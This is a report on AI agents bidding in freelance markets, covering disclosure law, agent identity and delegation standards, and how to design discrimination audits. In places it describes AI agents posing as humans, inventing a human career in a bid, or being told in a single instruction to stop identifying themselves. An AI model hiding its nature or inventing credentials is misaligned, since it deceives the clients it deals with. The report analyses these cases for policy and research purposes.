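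Suppose the tree-care company is in France and an agent writes a bid and sends it to the company. The European Commission (2026), in guidelines published in July, lists negotiating and concluding contracts among the tasks in which agents must identify themselves. A single exchange can trigger this duty, even if the agent makes contact first. The Commission also expects the agent to say whom it acts for. That duty has a weaker legal basis, because the AI Act requires only that people learn they are dealing with an AI, and the guidelines don't bind courts.

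The agent must disclose that it is an AI no later than the first contact, and again whenever someone asks. A label at the top of the message would be enough, but a clause in the website's terms or a vague word such as "assistant" would not.

The exception for obvious cases is too narrow to help most bidders. It applies only if an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with an AI, and the Commission explains that people can know AI agents exist without recognising one. A profile with a person's name and photograph makes the agent harder to recognise. An agent that hires people through RentAHuman, where workers expect their client to be an AI, might have a better claim to the exception.

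The disclosure duty doesn't apply when a person properly reviews the AI's text and sends it herself. Nora can send a draft without a label if she spends ten minutes editing it, but if she approves forty drafts with one click each, she has hardly reviewed them. The European Commission warns providers not to use the possibility of human review to avoid disclosure.

Article 50 puts this duty on the provider of the agent, not on the person who uses it. If Nora buys an agent that identifies itself and tells it not to, she doesn't seem to break this part of the law. The provider may have to build an agent that refuses such instructions, which is difficult, since one sentence was enough to stop most of the models in *RealityTest* from identifying themselves. If Nora builds the agent herself, she may become its provider and take on the duty, but a regulator would have to find her to enforce it.

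### Why California's law depends on intent

California's bot law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message and encourage a purchase or sale. Failing to disclose a bot without that intent does not violate the law, and anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under it.

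Suppose an agent runs Nora's account and invents ten years of experience in a bid. The law probably applies, because the bid offers a service for sale and the false claim deceives the client about the bid's content. But if the agent quotes a price, attaches animations that it really made and doesn't mention that it is an AI, it would be hard to show any deception about the content.

*Business and Professions Code section 17940* leaves another gap because it defines a bot as an automated account where "all or substantially all" of the activity is not the result of a person. If Nora approves the drafts, accepts the offers and handles the payments, her account may not count as a bot.

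| How the bid reaches the client | EU Article 50 | California's bot law |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sends it and invents a human career | Provider must ensure disclosure | Probably illegal without disclosure |
| An agent sends a truthful bid and doesn't mention AI | Provider must ensure disclosure | Probably legal |
| Nora approves forty drafts with one click each | Provider probably must ensure disclosure | Probably legal |
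| Nora edits the AI's draft and sends it | No duty to disclose | Legal |

A broader Californian bill, AB 410, would have required every bot to identify itself as a bot before any interaction and to answer truthfully when asked. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection conceded in its analysis, *AB 410* (2025), that bad actors probably wouldn't comply, but argued that disclosure by everyone else would make people more alert to bots. The bill stalled in committee in August 2025, according to the California Legislature's record, *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025).

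California passed a narrower law in September 2026. It forbids businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from presenting customer-service chatbots as human, and it exempts channels reserved for business-to-business communication (full text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609*, 2026). It does not cover an agent that bids for work on a freelancer's behalf.

### When is it still the same agent?

Chan and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose an identifier for each instance of an AI system. An instance could be as small as one chat session. Unlike a label, an ID would show the client which agent sent a bid. Anyone who deals with that agent could use the ID to look up information about it, which on a freelance platform might include its developer, past contracts and complaints. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that IDs would make it possible to act against the particular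 agents that cause harm. A platform then wouldn't have to block everyone who uses the same product.

Deciding what counts as the same agent is harder. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) defines an instance as the running software and model, plus its state, memory and history. Clones need separate IDs, and a sub-agent's ID should link back to the agent that created it.

An agent might earn five-star ratings with Fable 5.2 before its principal switches to a cheaper model. Judging by the Remote Labor Index, the share of acceptable projects could easily fall by half, so the old ratings would mislead clients if the agent kept the same ID. But issuing a new ID after every change would erase an honestly run agent's reputation with each software update, and would let a principal with bad ratings shed them by changing a setting. A platform could keep one ID but show which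 model earned each rating.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which tell agents apart within one domain, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. Upwork could track an agent with a local ID, but the agent's ratings could transfer to Fiverr only if both sites recognised the same ID.

### How a signature proves where a message came from

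An ID written in a message proves nothing by itself, because anyone can copy it. A digital signature solves this problem. The agent's operator creates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. To send a message m, the software computes

σ = Sign(private key, m)

and attaches σ. The recipient then runs

Verify(public key, m, σ)

The check succeeds only if σ came from the matching private key and nobody has altered m.

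Under HTTP Message Signatures, a standard for web traffic, the agent signs parts of each request, such as the web address and the time, and the website checks the signature against a published key. Software more commonly identifies itself with a user-agent string, a line of text that names the program, but any program can put Chrome's name there.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, so a website can confirm that a request came from that product. But the signature doesn't show which customer gave the instruction or what that customer allowed the agent to do.

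### One bid with a signed delegation

People already delegate access to their accounts through OAuth, the standard behind screens that ask whether an app may use an account. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, explains that OAuth assumes a person is present to give consent and that delegation goes only one step. An agent that works overnight and passes part of the job to another agent breaks both assumptions. Without changes to OAuth, the agent either reuses the person's token, so the website can't tell them apart, or gets a permanent key that gives it too much access.

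Several proposals extend OAuth and the related login standard OpenID Connect so that an agent can show who authorised it. Under such a scheme, Nora's bid might work like this:

1. A bank, a government or the platform checks Nora's identity and signs a credential that links her to her public key.
2. Nora signs a statement that agent 17, which has its own key, may bid up to $500 on animation jobs until 31 December but may not accept a contract.
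3. The agent finds the tree-care company's job and writes a proposal for $200. It signs the text, the price and the job number, and attaches Nora's statement and credential.
4. The company's software checks all three signatures, compares the bid with Nora's limits, and confirms that she hasn't withdrawn her authorisation.

Because the agent signs the job number, nobody can copy the bid to another job. The expiry date limits the damage if someone steals the agent's key.

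Agent 17 might ask a helper agent to bid on its behalf, which adds another link to the chain. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), one of the proposals, requires the recipient's system to validate the whole chain. No agent can pass on more authority than it has. If S₀ is the set of things Nora may do, S₁ what she allows agent 17 to do, and S₂ what agent 17 allows its helper to do, then

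S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀

so each set lies inside the one before it. If the helper bids $700, the check fails even though every signature is genuine.

When every check succeeds, the company knows in whose name the bid was made, that nobody has altered it, and that the agent had authority to make it. The company could get the same assurance from a platform it trusts, such as Upwork, which already ties each connected agent to a user's account. Signatures matter more when the agent contacts the client by email or works across several sites.

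### What can a dishonest principal still hide?

Nora can give the agent her own private key. Its bids then carry her signature and nothing to show that she delegated the work, so the company will think she sent them herself. A signature shows which key was used, but not who or what used it. A phone that requires her fingerprint for each signature makes this less convenient, but she can still approve forty signatures carelessly, just as she could approve forty drafts.

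A person can also sell her identity. A delegation made under a borrowed identity, like those the North Korean IT workers used, would pass every check. The company could still give the police a name, but it might be a victim's.

The agent's private instructions stay hidden too. Nora may have told it to exaggerate her experience or to match a rival's price. Her signature would make the lie easier to trace, but the company would still have to discover it. The delegation also doesn't show who will make the animation.

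### Proof of a unique person

A principal who can collect several identities can sign for several agents that seem unrelated. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose credentials that let people show they are real without revealing who they are. In one possible design, an issuer gives each person at most one credential, after an in-person visit or a passport check. The credential contains a secret number s that the issuer never sees. When Nora joins a site, her phone computes a pseudonym

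P = H(s, site name)

where H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The phone also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the site that P comes from a valid credential without revealing s or Nora's name. If she tries to open another account on the same site, P comes out the same and the site can refuse. On a different site P is different, so the two sites can't use it to match their records.

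The credential proves that a person obtained it but doesn't show who is using it, so Nora's agent can use it as easily as she can. Still, someone who wants fifty accounts now needs credentials from fifty people, which makes it harder to rig bids or trade fake ratings. If a site accepts credentials from four issuers that don't compare records, however, one person may be able to open four accounts.

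### Standards and deployed agents

Common standards for identifying AI agents are at an early stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which describes a possible project. NIST (2026) asked for comments on how to identify agents, limit their authority, audit them, and ensure that nobody can later deny what an agent did. The project would adapt the existing standards OAuth and OpenID Connect and look for ways to trace each action to the person who authorised it (Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*).

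NIST received more than 600 formal responses, and one of the paper's authors was due to present the next steps at a conference on 10 November, according to the programme entry (Galluzzo 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). When *AI Identity* appeared in April, there was still no standard format for a chain of delegation. Without one, a client's software may not be able to read a delegation that another company's agent presents. Another possible route in the EU is its digital identity wallets, which the European Commission suggests could store credentials for agents.

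At the end of 2025, few deployed agents identified themselves in a way that others could check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 prominent agents.

| What the developers documented | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No default practice of disclosing that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| Stable user-agent strings and internet addresses that websites can check | 7 |
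| Web traffic made to look like a person's browser | 6 |
| Signed web requests | 1 |

The researchers didn't test the agents, so the 21 may disclose more in practice than their developers document. In Xu and Malkin's experiment, the browser agents that completed a survey nearly always disclosed their use of AI. The index also leaves out single-purpose agents, probably including most software that only applies for jobs. Its data end seven months before Article 50 took effect, and some developers may have changed their products since. Business platforms usually left disclosure to their customers, but under Article 50 the provider has to design it into the system.

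### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Comet, one of the agents in the index, led to a lawsuit over whether agents must identify themselves. It is a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, and its assistant can log into a user's Amazon account and shop for them. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and bar them from the parts of the site that need a login (Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026)). Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

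Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts. The court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access, even if the account holders had (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)).

On 4 August an appeals court cancelled that order. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the court reasoned that the federal statute punishes a person who gains access without permission, and it called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." It concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users of agents into criminals. They limited the ruling to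 the anti-hacking laws and the facts before them, and sent the case back to the district court.

The ruling doesn't give agents a right to stay anonymous. In a footnote, the court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. If other courts follow this reasoning, Upwork could suspend Nora for connecting an unapproved agent, but it would struggle to use the federal anti-hacking law against the agent's maker. European law would put the duty to disclose on the maker.

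### Privacy, exclusion and platform power

If every bid includes proof that Nora is its principal, the client's screener learns her name and could discriminate based on the sex or ethnicity the name suggests. The platform could check her identity and show the client only a pseudonym and the word "verified". But under the EU guidelines, an agent should disclose whom it acts for, and it isn't clear whether a pseudonym would be enough. Identifiers also create a record of what people's agents do, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

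Some people can't easily prove who they are. A refugee may have no passport, and someone who has changed her name may have documents that don't match. A platform can help by accepting more kinds of evidence from more issuers, but each extra issuer makes it easier for one person to hold several credentials. The platform therefore has to choose between excluding some honest people and admitting more duplicate accounts. An auditor should compare how often people from different groups fail the identity check, because those who fail never appear in the platform's selection rates.

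Identification also lets a platform choose which agents to admit. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon's ban was meant to stifle AI rivals (Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026)). The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute also opposed Amazon's broad reading of the anti-hacking laws (*Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*). Upwork would face a similar conflict of interest if it had to decide whether to admit agents that compete with its own assistant, Uma.

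Websites also have good reasons to know what is visiting them, such as stopping attacks. Staufer points out in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that websites can no longer distinguish people, legitimate agents and scrapers. In July, Cloudflare, which manages traffic for many websites, began sorting AI traffic into search, agents and training (PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds*). An open standard would let any site check a signature without relying on a company like Cloudflare, but each site would still have to decide whose signatures to trust.

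### Why identify an agent when rivals stay silent?

A principal who discloses that her agent is an AI pays for credentials, accepts limits on the agent and risks losing clients who dislike AI. She can avoid all of this by passing the agent off as a person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that a party that deals only with agents can require an ID before any interaction, while others may find this harder. For example, RentAHuman could require an ID from every client that is supposed to be an agent, but Upwork can't reject every bid without an agent ID, because its human freelancers don't have one.

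The incentive to hide depends on what the principal could lose. Suppose a labelled bid is less likely to win by a probability d, the job is worth V to the principal, the platform catches a share c of hidden agents' bids, and it closes the account when it catches one. If the account is worth A to its owner, hiding pays when

d × V > c × A

If a label identifying a bidder as an AI agent cuts its chance of winning a $200 job from 10% to 7%, hiding the agent is worth $6 per bid. If the platform catches 1% of bids from hidden agents and closes the accounts responsible, hiding pays only for accounts worth less than $600. A new account under an invented name is worth almost nothing, because its owner can open another. If each person can have only one account, losing it means losing all future income from the site. Personhood credentials could enforce that limit and make the penalty much more effective,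 although they can't detect a hidden agent.

These credentials would also make mistaken bans more harmful, because a freelancer whom the platform wrongly banned as an agent couldn't open a new account and start again. A platform that adopts them therefore needs more reliable evidence and a quick way to appeal to a person.

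## How would an audit of a market with both people and AI agents be designed?

No one seems to have published an audit of a freelance platform where AI agents both bid for work and hire, so the design below is an illustration with invented reply rates. The auditor sends one bid to each of several thousand jobs and compares the replies. Each bid randomly varies the bidder's name, whether a person or an AI wrote the text, and whether it carries an AI label. The comparison can show whether bidders lose work by disclosing AI use. Because bidders compete with one another, it can't show what would happen if every agent's bid were labelled. The platform has to test that itself, by choosing jobs at random and labelling every agent's bid on them.

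### Twelve versions of a bid

Suppose the auditor picks new animation jobs at random. For each one, a computer draws three traits, each independently of the others.

| Trait | Versions |
|---|---|
| Label | "An AI agent wrote this proposal", "I wrote this proposal myself", or nothing |
| Author of the text | A person or an AI model |
| Name | A woman's or a man's |

Combining three labels, two authors and two names gives 12 cells. A third of the AI-written bids falsely carry the note "I wrote this proposal myself". The auditor needs those bids to separate the effect of the text from the effect of who the client believes wrote it. Every bid also includes a promise that the named animator will do the work, because a client who expects an agent to make the animation may reject the bid for that reason instead.

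Both writers work from the same sheet of facts, so neither can add a qualification, and they finish the text before the computer draws a name. Yashwant and colleagues also write the qualifications in their test résumés before adding the personal trait, because a model that writes both together may change how qualified the candidate seems.

For two weeks the auditor records whether the client replies, whether an offer follows, and at what price. Comparing prices can be misleading because only some bidders get offers. If the AI label puts off all but the keenest clients, the remaining offers may be higher, and the label will seem to raise pay. It is safer to vary the asking price at random too. If asking for $10 more lowers the reply rate by one percentage point and the label lowers it by two, the label reduces an animator's chance of a reply about as much as asking for $20 more.

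### How many bids does the audit need?

Suppose clients reply to 8% of unlabelled bids and the auditor wants to detect a fall to 6%. The sample-size formula for callback gaps gives about 2,550 bids per label, or 7,650 for all three labels.

Adding more traits doesn't have to raise the number of bids needed. Half the bids under each label have a woman's name, so names affect every label equally and the auditor can average over them. But to compare individual combinations of label and name, she needs 2,550 bids for each combination.

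| Traits varied | Cells | Bids needed to compare labels | Bids needed to compare single cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 3 | 7,650 | 7,650 |
| Label and author | 6 | 7,650 | 15,300 |
| Label, author and two kinds of name | 12 | 7,650 | 30,600 |
| Label, author and four kinds of name | 24 | 7,650 | 61,200 |

Testing whether the label's penalty is two points larger for women than for men also takes about 30,600 bids. The audit has to compare two gaps, each measured on half the bids, which quadruples the sample needed.

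Twelve cells make 66 pairs. If the auditor tests every pair at the 5% level, about three will look significant by chance, so she should choose one primary comparison before she sends the first bid. A good choice is to compare the reply rates for bids with the AI label and bids with no label, because a freelancer who uses an agent has to decide between those two. She can still report the gap between men's and women's names, but as a secondary result. With 7,650 bids, she can reliably detect a gap of about 1.6 points or more.

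### Why send only one bid to each job?

Kline and colleagues sent applications in matched pairs. Without pairing, they would have needed about three times as many applications. An auditor could likewise send each client one labelled and one unlabelled bid, but bids on the same job affect each other.

If a researcher sends every employer two applications with white names and two with Black names, each Black-named applicant competes against two white-named applicants, while each white-named applicant competes against only one. The callback gap therefore combines the effect of an applicant's own name with the effect of the other applicants' names. Phillips (2017), in *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities Are Present?*, looked for effects of other applicants' traits in seven earlier experiments that had randomly varied traits such as age or neighbourhood.

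On average, improving one fictitious applicant raised the callbacks of the others competing with it by 31% of the benefit to the improved applicant, with a 95% interval from 13% to 49%. Employers may judge the whole pool by the applicants they see, and advertise again if it looks weak.

If race has spillovers in the same proportion, matched designs understate discrimination by 19% on average, and Bertrand and Mullainathan's design understates it by 38%. That assumption is very uncertain, and Phillips calculates that measuring the spillover from race directly in a housing experiment would take about 100,000 applications.

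A freelance client could react similarly. Two bids labelled as AI might convince her that bots have overrun the site, and she might close the job without answering anyone. Freelance jobs also attract so few bidders that one or two extra bids matter. Phillips cites an average of 17 applicants for technical jobs on oDesk, which later became part of Upwork. In his model, the spillover falls from 36% of the direct effect with 25 real applicants to 13% with 200.

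An audit can avoid the bias from matched applications by sending one application per job, or by sending several and drawing each one's traits independently. Both options reduce precision somewhat. But in simulations based on Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, an unmatched design had about a sixth of the mean squared error of a matched one, a measure that combines bias with chance variation. Matched designs did better only with fewer than about 100 jobs. These results aren't conclusive, because they assume that the estimated bias is real, but an audit of 7,650 jobs is large enough to tolerate the loss of precision.

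### What if every agent's bid carried a label?

Even with one bid per job, the audit measures how a label affects one bidder when nothing changes for the others. A platform that plans to label all agents needs to know the effect of labelling them all at once.

Suppose ten equally good bidders, all using agents, compete for a job. The client always hires one of them, and a label halves a bidder's appeal. If five bidders carry the label, each has a 6.7% chance of winning, half the 13.3% chance of each unlabelled bidder. But if a rule made all ten carry it, each would have a 10% chance, the same as if none did, because there would be no unlabelled rivals to lose work to.

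Researchers call this interference. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021), which covers freelancing, ridesharing and lodging, cites studies in which the resulting bias was as large as the effect being measured.

A platform can avoid much of the bias by randomising jobs instead of bids, labelling every agent's bid on half the jobs and none on the other half. *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (Johari and Murthy, 2026) gives theoretical support for this, concluding that a platform should generally randomise the side of the market with fewer participants. With 17 bidders per job, that side is jobs. The smaller side limits the number of deals, so a treatment applied to part of the larger side can shift deals between treated and untreated participants without creating any. The larger side offers a bigger sample, but most of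 its members make no deal and add little information.

When neither side of a market is clearly smaller, a platform could randomise both sides. In *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms*, Johari, Li and Liskovich (2020) found that suitable versions of this design have fairly low bias in such markets. Their model resembles holiday rentals more than freelance work. Customers arrive one at a time and book a listing, which can't refuse and then disappears from the market. An animator can turn a client down or take three jobs at once, so their findings apply only roughly to freelance work.

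Randomising jobs has a statistical price, because one client decides on all the bids for a job. If each job has m bids and the outcomes of bids on the same job have a correlation of ρ, the experiment needs

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

times as many bids. With 17 bids per job and a correlation of 0.1, that is 2.6 times as many, or about 6,600 per group. Those bids come from only 390 jobs, however, because the platform can use every bid on a job. It should also give a client the same treatment each time she posts, or what she learns from one job will influence the next.

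### What changes when the client is an agent?

The auditor should analyse human clients and AI clients separately, since they may react in opposite ways. Suppose 70% of clients are people, who reply to labelled bids two percentage points less often than to unlabelled ones, and 30% are agents, which reply four points more often. An audit that pooled the two groups would measure a fall of only 0.2 points and would probably miss both effects.

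An auditor can usually bid on a live job only once, but with a copy of the agent and its memory, she can submit the same bid 20 times. She should hide any test of the effect of names among bids of different quality, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, and include a planted control.

Yashwant and colleagues include unqualified candidates, because a biased screener may promote a weak applicant from a favoured group as well as reject a good one from another. They also recommend using one family of models to write the test applications and another to score them, so that a preference for text from the same model family isn't mistaken for bias about sex or age.

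The auditor needs a log of each decision that includes the agent's instructions, the bids in the order and form the agent received them, any scores, and whether a person approved the result. The auditor might find from the log that the platform's software removed the label before the agent read the bid, in which case the label could not have affected the decision.

The log should also record the exact version of the model. At 100 bids a day, the live test would last about 11 weeks, and some clients' agents are likely to switch models during that time. If the auditor sends equal numbers of bids with each label every day, a switch will affect all the labels alike. She can then compare the results before and after the switch.

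### Live, with the platform, or in a simulation?

| Setting | What the auditor gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Live, without the platform's knowledge | Real clients who don't know about the test | New accounts have no ratings, and the auditor controls only her own bids |
| With the platform's cooperation | Whole-job randomisation, freelancers with real histories, and records of rejections and payments | The platform may withhold data or try to block publication |
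| A simulated copy of the market | The same job with and without the label, at no cost to anyone | Simulated clients may not behave like real ones |

A live test with invented profiles can show how clients treat newcomers but not established freelancers, because the auditor would have to fake reviews to give a profile a work history. To study established freelancers, a platform could ask them for permission to vary the label, or even the name, that clients see. The auditor should insist on the right to publish any findings, as in Bommasani and colleagues' agreement with pymetrics, which gave the company no veto over them.

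A simulation can reveal mistakes in the analysis before they affect the real audit. The auditor can also add a small cartel to the simulation and check whether her bid-rigging screens detect it. But she chooses how the simulated clients behave, so their dislike of a label is an assumption, not a result. It would make sense to start with a simulation, rely on the platform's experiment for the main result, and then run a small live test to check that the platform behaves the same way when it doesn't know it is being watched.

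### Is it legal to send fictitious bids?

In the United States, fake bids can break a platform's terms but probably don't break the main federal anti-hacking law. Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to create fake job seekers and employers on hiring websites to test whether the sites' rankings discriminate. The sites' terms forbid false information, so the two joined a lawsuit to establish that the research would not be a crime.

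In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that breaching a public website's terms is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. For access to be a crime, a user has to get past a barrier such as a password check. The judge worried that the government's reading would turn "each webmaster into his own legislature". The researchers appealed because one judge's opinion didn't stop the government from prosecuting them, according to the ACLU of DC's page *Sandvig v. Barr*, written by their lawyers. They dropped the appeal after the Supreme Court read the law narrowly in another case in 2021.

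The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that a breach of terms may still lead to civil liability, and a platform can always close the accounts. The judge did not decide whether using false or borrowed business credentials would be a crime, so an auditor who passes an identity check with someone else's documents is in a much weaker legal position. The judge also did not decide what effect a letter telling a researcher to stay off the site would have.

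Wilson and Mislove planned to state in every profile that the person or job was not real. This notice protects other users and can still work for testing a ranking algorithm. But the notice would ruin a test of clients, because both human and AI clients would read it and have no reason to answer a bidder who doesn't exist.

An agent that sends an unlabelled bid to a client in the EU may break the AI Act's disclosure rule, so a person should properly review and send each AI-written bid.

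### Can a tester sue?

American courts have let some testers sue over the discrimination they uncover. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), a Black tester said that a property company had falsely told her it had no apartments available. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a tester in her position could sue even if she never meant to rent one, but her own tester claim failed because she had filed it too late. A white tester who had received truthful answers could not sue as a tester.

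The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000) extended this reasoning to jobs. Two Black students had applied for a receptionist job as part of a test, and the company offered the job to their white counterparts. The court let the students sue under Title VII, which is consistent with the EEOC's *Whether "testers" can file charges and litigate claims of employment discrimination* (1996). But the court did not let them sue under Section 1981, which protects the right to make contracts, because they had promised to refuse any offer.

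The distinction matters for freelance work, which Section 1981 covers and Title VII generally doesn't. An animator who wants the job may have a better claim than a tester who would refuse it. But if she bids with fictitious credentials, a court might object that the client could have cancelled the contract anyway. An invented bidder suffers no injury, so an audit with fictitious bids is probably more useful as evidence for real applicants than as the basis of a lawsuit.

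The company can also bring legal claims against the testers. In the receptionist case, it accused them of fraud, and the trial judge gave up jurisdiction over that claim without deciding it. Roos argues in *No Harm, No Fraud* that state fraud claims against employment testers are invalid.

### Researcher access in the EU

European researchers can sometimes request a platform's records instead of creating their own data. Since 29 October 2025, the Digital Services Act has allowed them to apply for internal data from very large platforms, according to the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025). Applicants must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish the results free of charge. The research has to concern a systemic risk in the EU, and harm to the right to non-discrimination counts as one. A national regulator normally has 80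 working days to send the platform a request or explain why it won't.

The right covers only services that the Commission has designated, which have more than 45 million monthly users. Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*, from July 2025, lists LinkedIn but no freelance marketplace. An auditor might therefore obtain records of how LinkedIn ranks candidates, but Upwork or Fiverr would have to share theirs voluntarily. The procedure also covers only existing data and does not give auditors permission to run experiments.

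### Clients' time and other people's jobs

If a client spends two minutes on each bid, 7,650 bids take 255 hours. At a reply rate of about 7% and ten minutes per reply, correspondence adds roughly 90 hours.

Real freelancers could lose more than that. If 17 people bid on each job and the auditor's bid is as attractive as theirs, the auditor will win one time in 18. If every client whose offer the auditor declines then abandons the project, real animators will lose 425 jobs over 7,650 bids. The actual number should be far smaller because many clients will hire the runner-up, but the auditor has to decline offers immediately, before the runner-up takes other work.

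She could avoid most of this harm by recruiting working animators, who would do the work if they won it, and randomising only the labels on bids they would have sent anyway. They couldn't honestly put "I wrote this proposal myself" on AI text or label their own writing as AI-written, so she could test only four of the six combinations of label and author. She could still measure how the AI label affects an AI-written bid. But the animators' names would stay the same, so a test for discrimination by name would still need fictitious bidders or the platform's help.

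An ethics board should review any version of the audit that deceives clients, and the auditor and the board should agree in advance on when to stop early. A broken promise to a client or a series of complaints might be enough reason to stop.

### What should the auditor publish?

Ratios alone are not enough. If an auditor reports only that labelled bids did 76% as well as unlabelled ones, nobody can tell whether chance explains the difference. If she reports 156 replies to 2,550 labelled bids and 204 replies to 2,550 unlabelled ones, a reader can calculate that the gap is 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 3.3. A published audit should include:

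- the primary comparison, the smallest effect that would matter and the planned sample, in a dated document filed before the first bid
- how the auditor chose the jobs, which ones she left out and how many other bids each received
- the number of bids, replies and offers in every cell, and every comparison she tested
- the exact wording of the labels and the instructions to whoever wrote the bids
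- for AI clients, the model version, settings, instructions, dates, order of bids and number of repeats
- the size of any planted disparity and the analysis's estimate of it
- who paid, what the platform supplied and whether anyone could block publication
- the offers she declined and the complaints she received

A verdict such as "pass" can depend on the choice of threshold. Yashwant and colleagues grade each result against a strict threshold for researchers and a looser, clearly marked one for executives and lawyers. A company could quote only the looser grade, so the auditor should print the underlying number beside both grades.

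Whether to publish the bids themselves is a harder decision. Other researchers need them to check that the human and AI versions were equally good, but once the texts are online, future models may train on them and recognise the next audit. The auditor could give the full set to another research team straight away and make it public when she no longer plans to use it.
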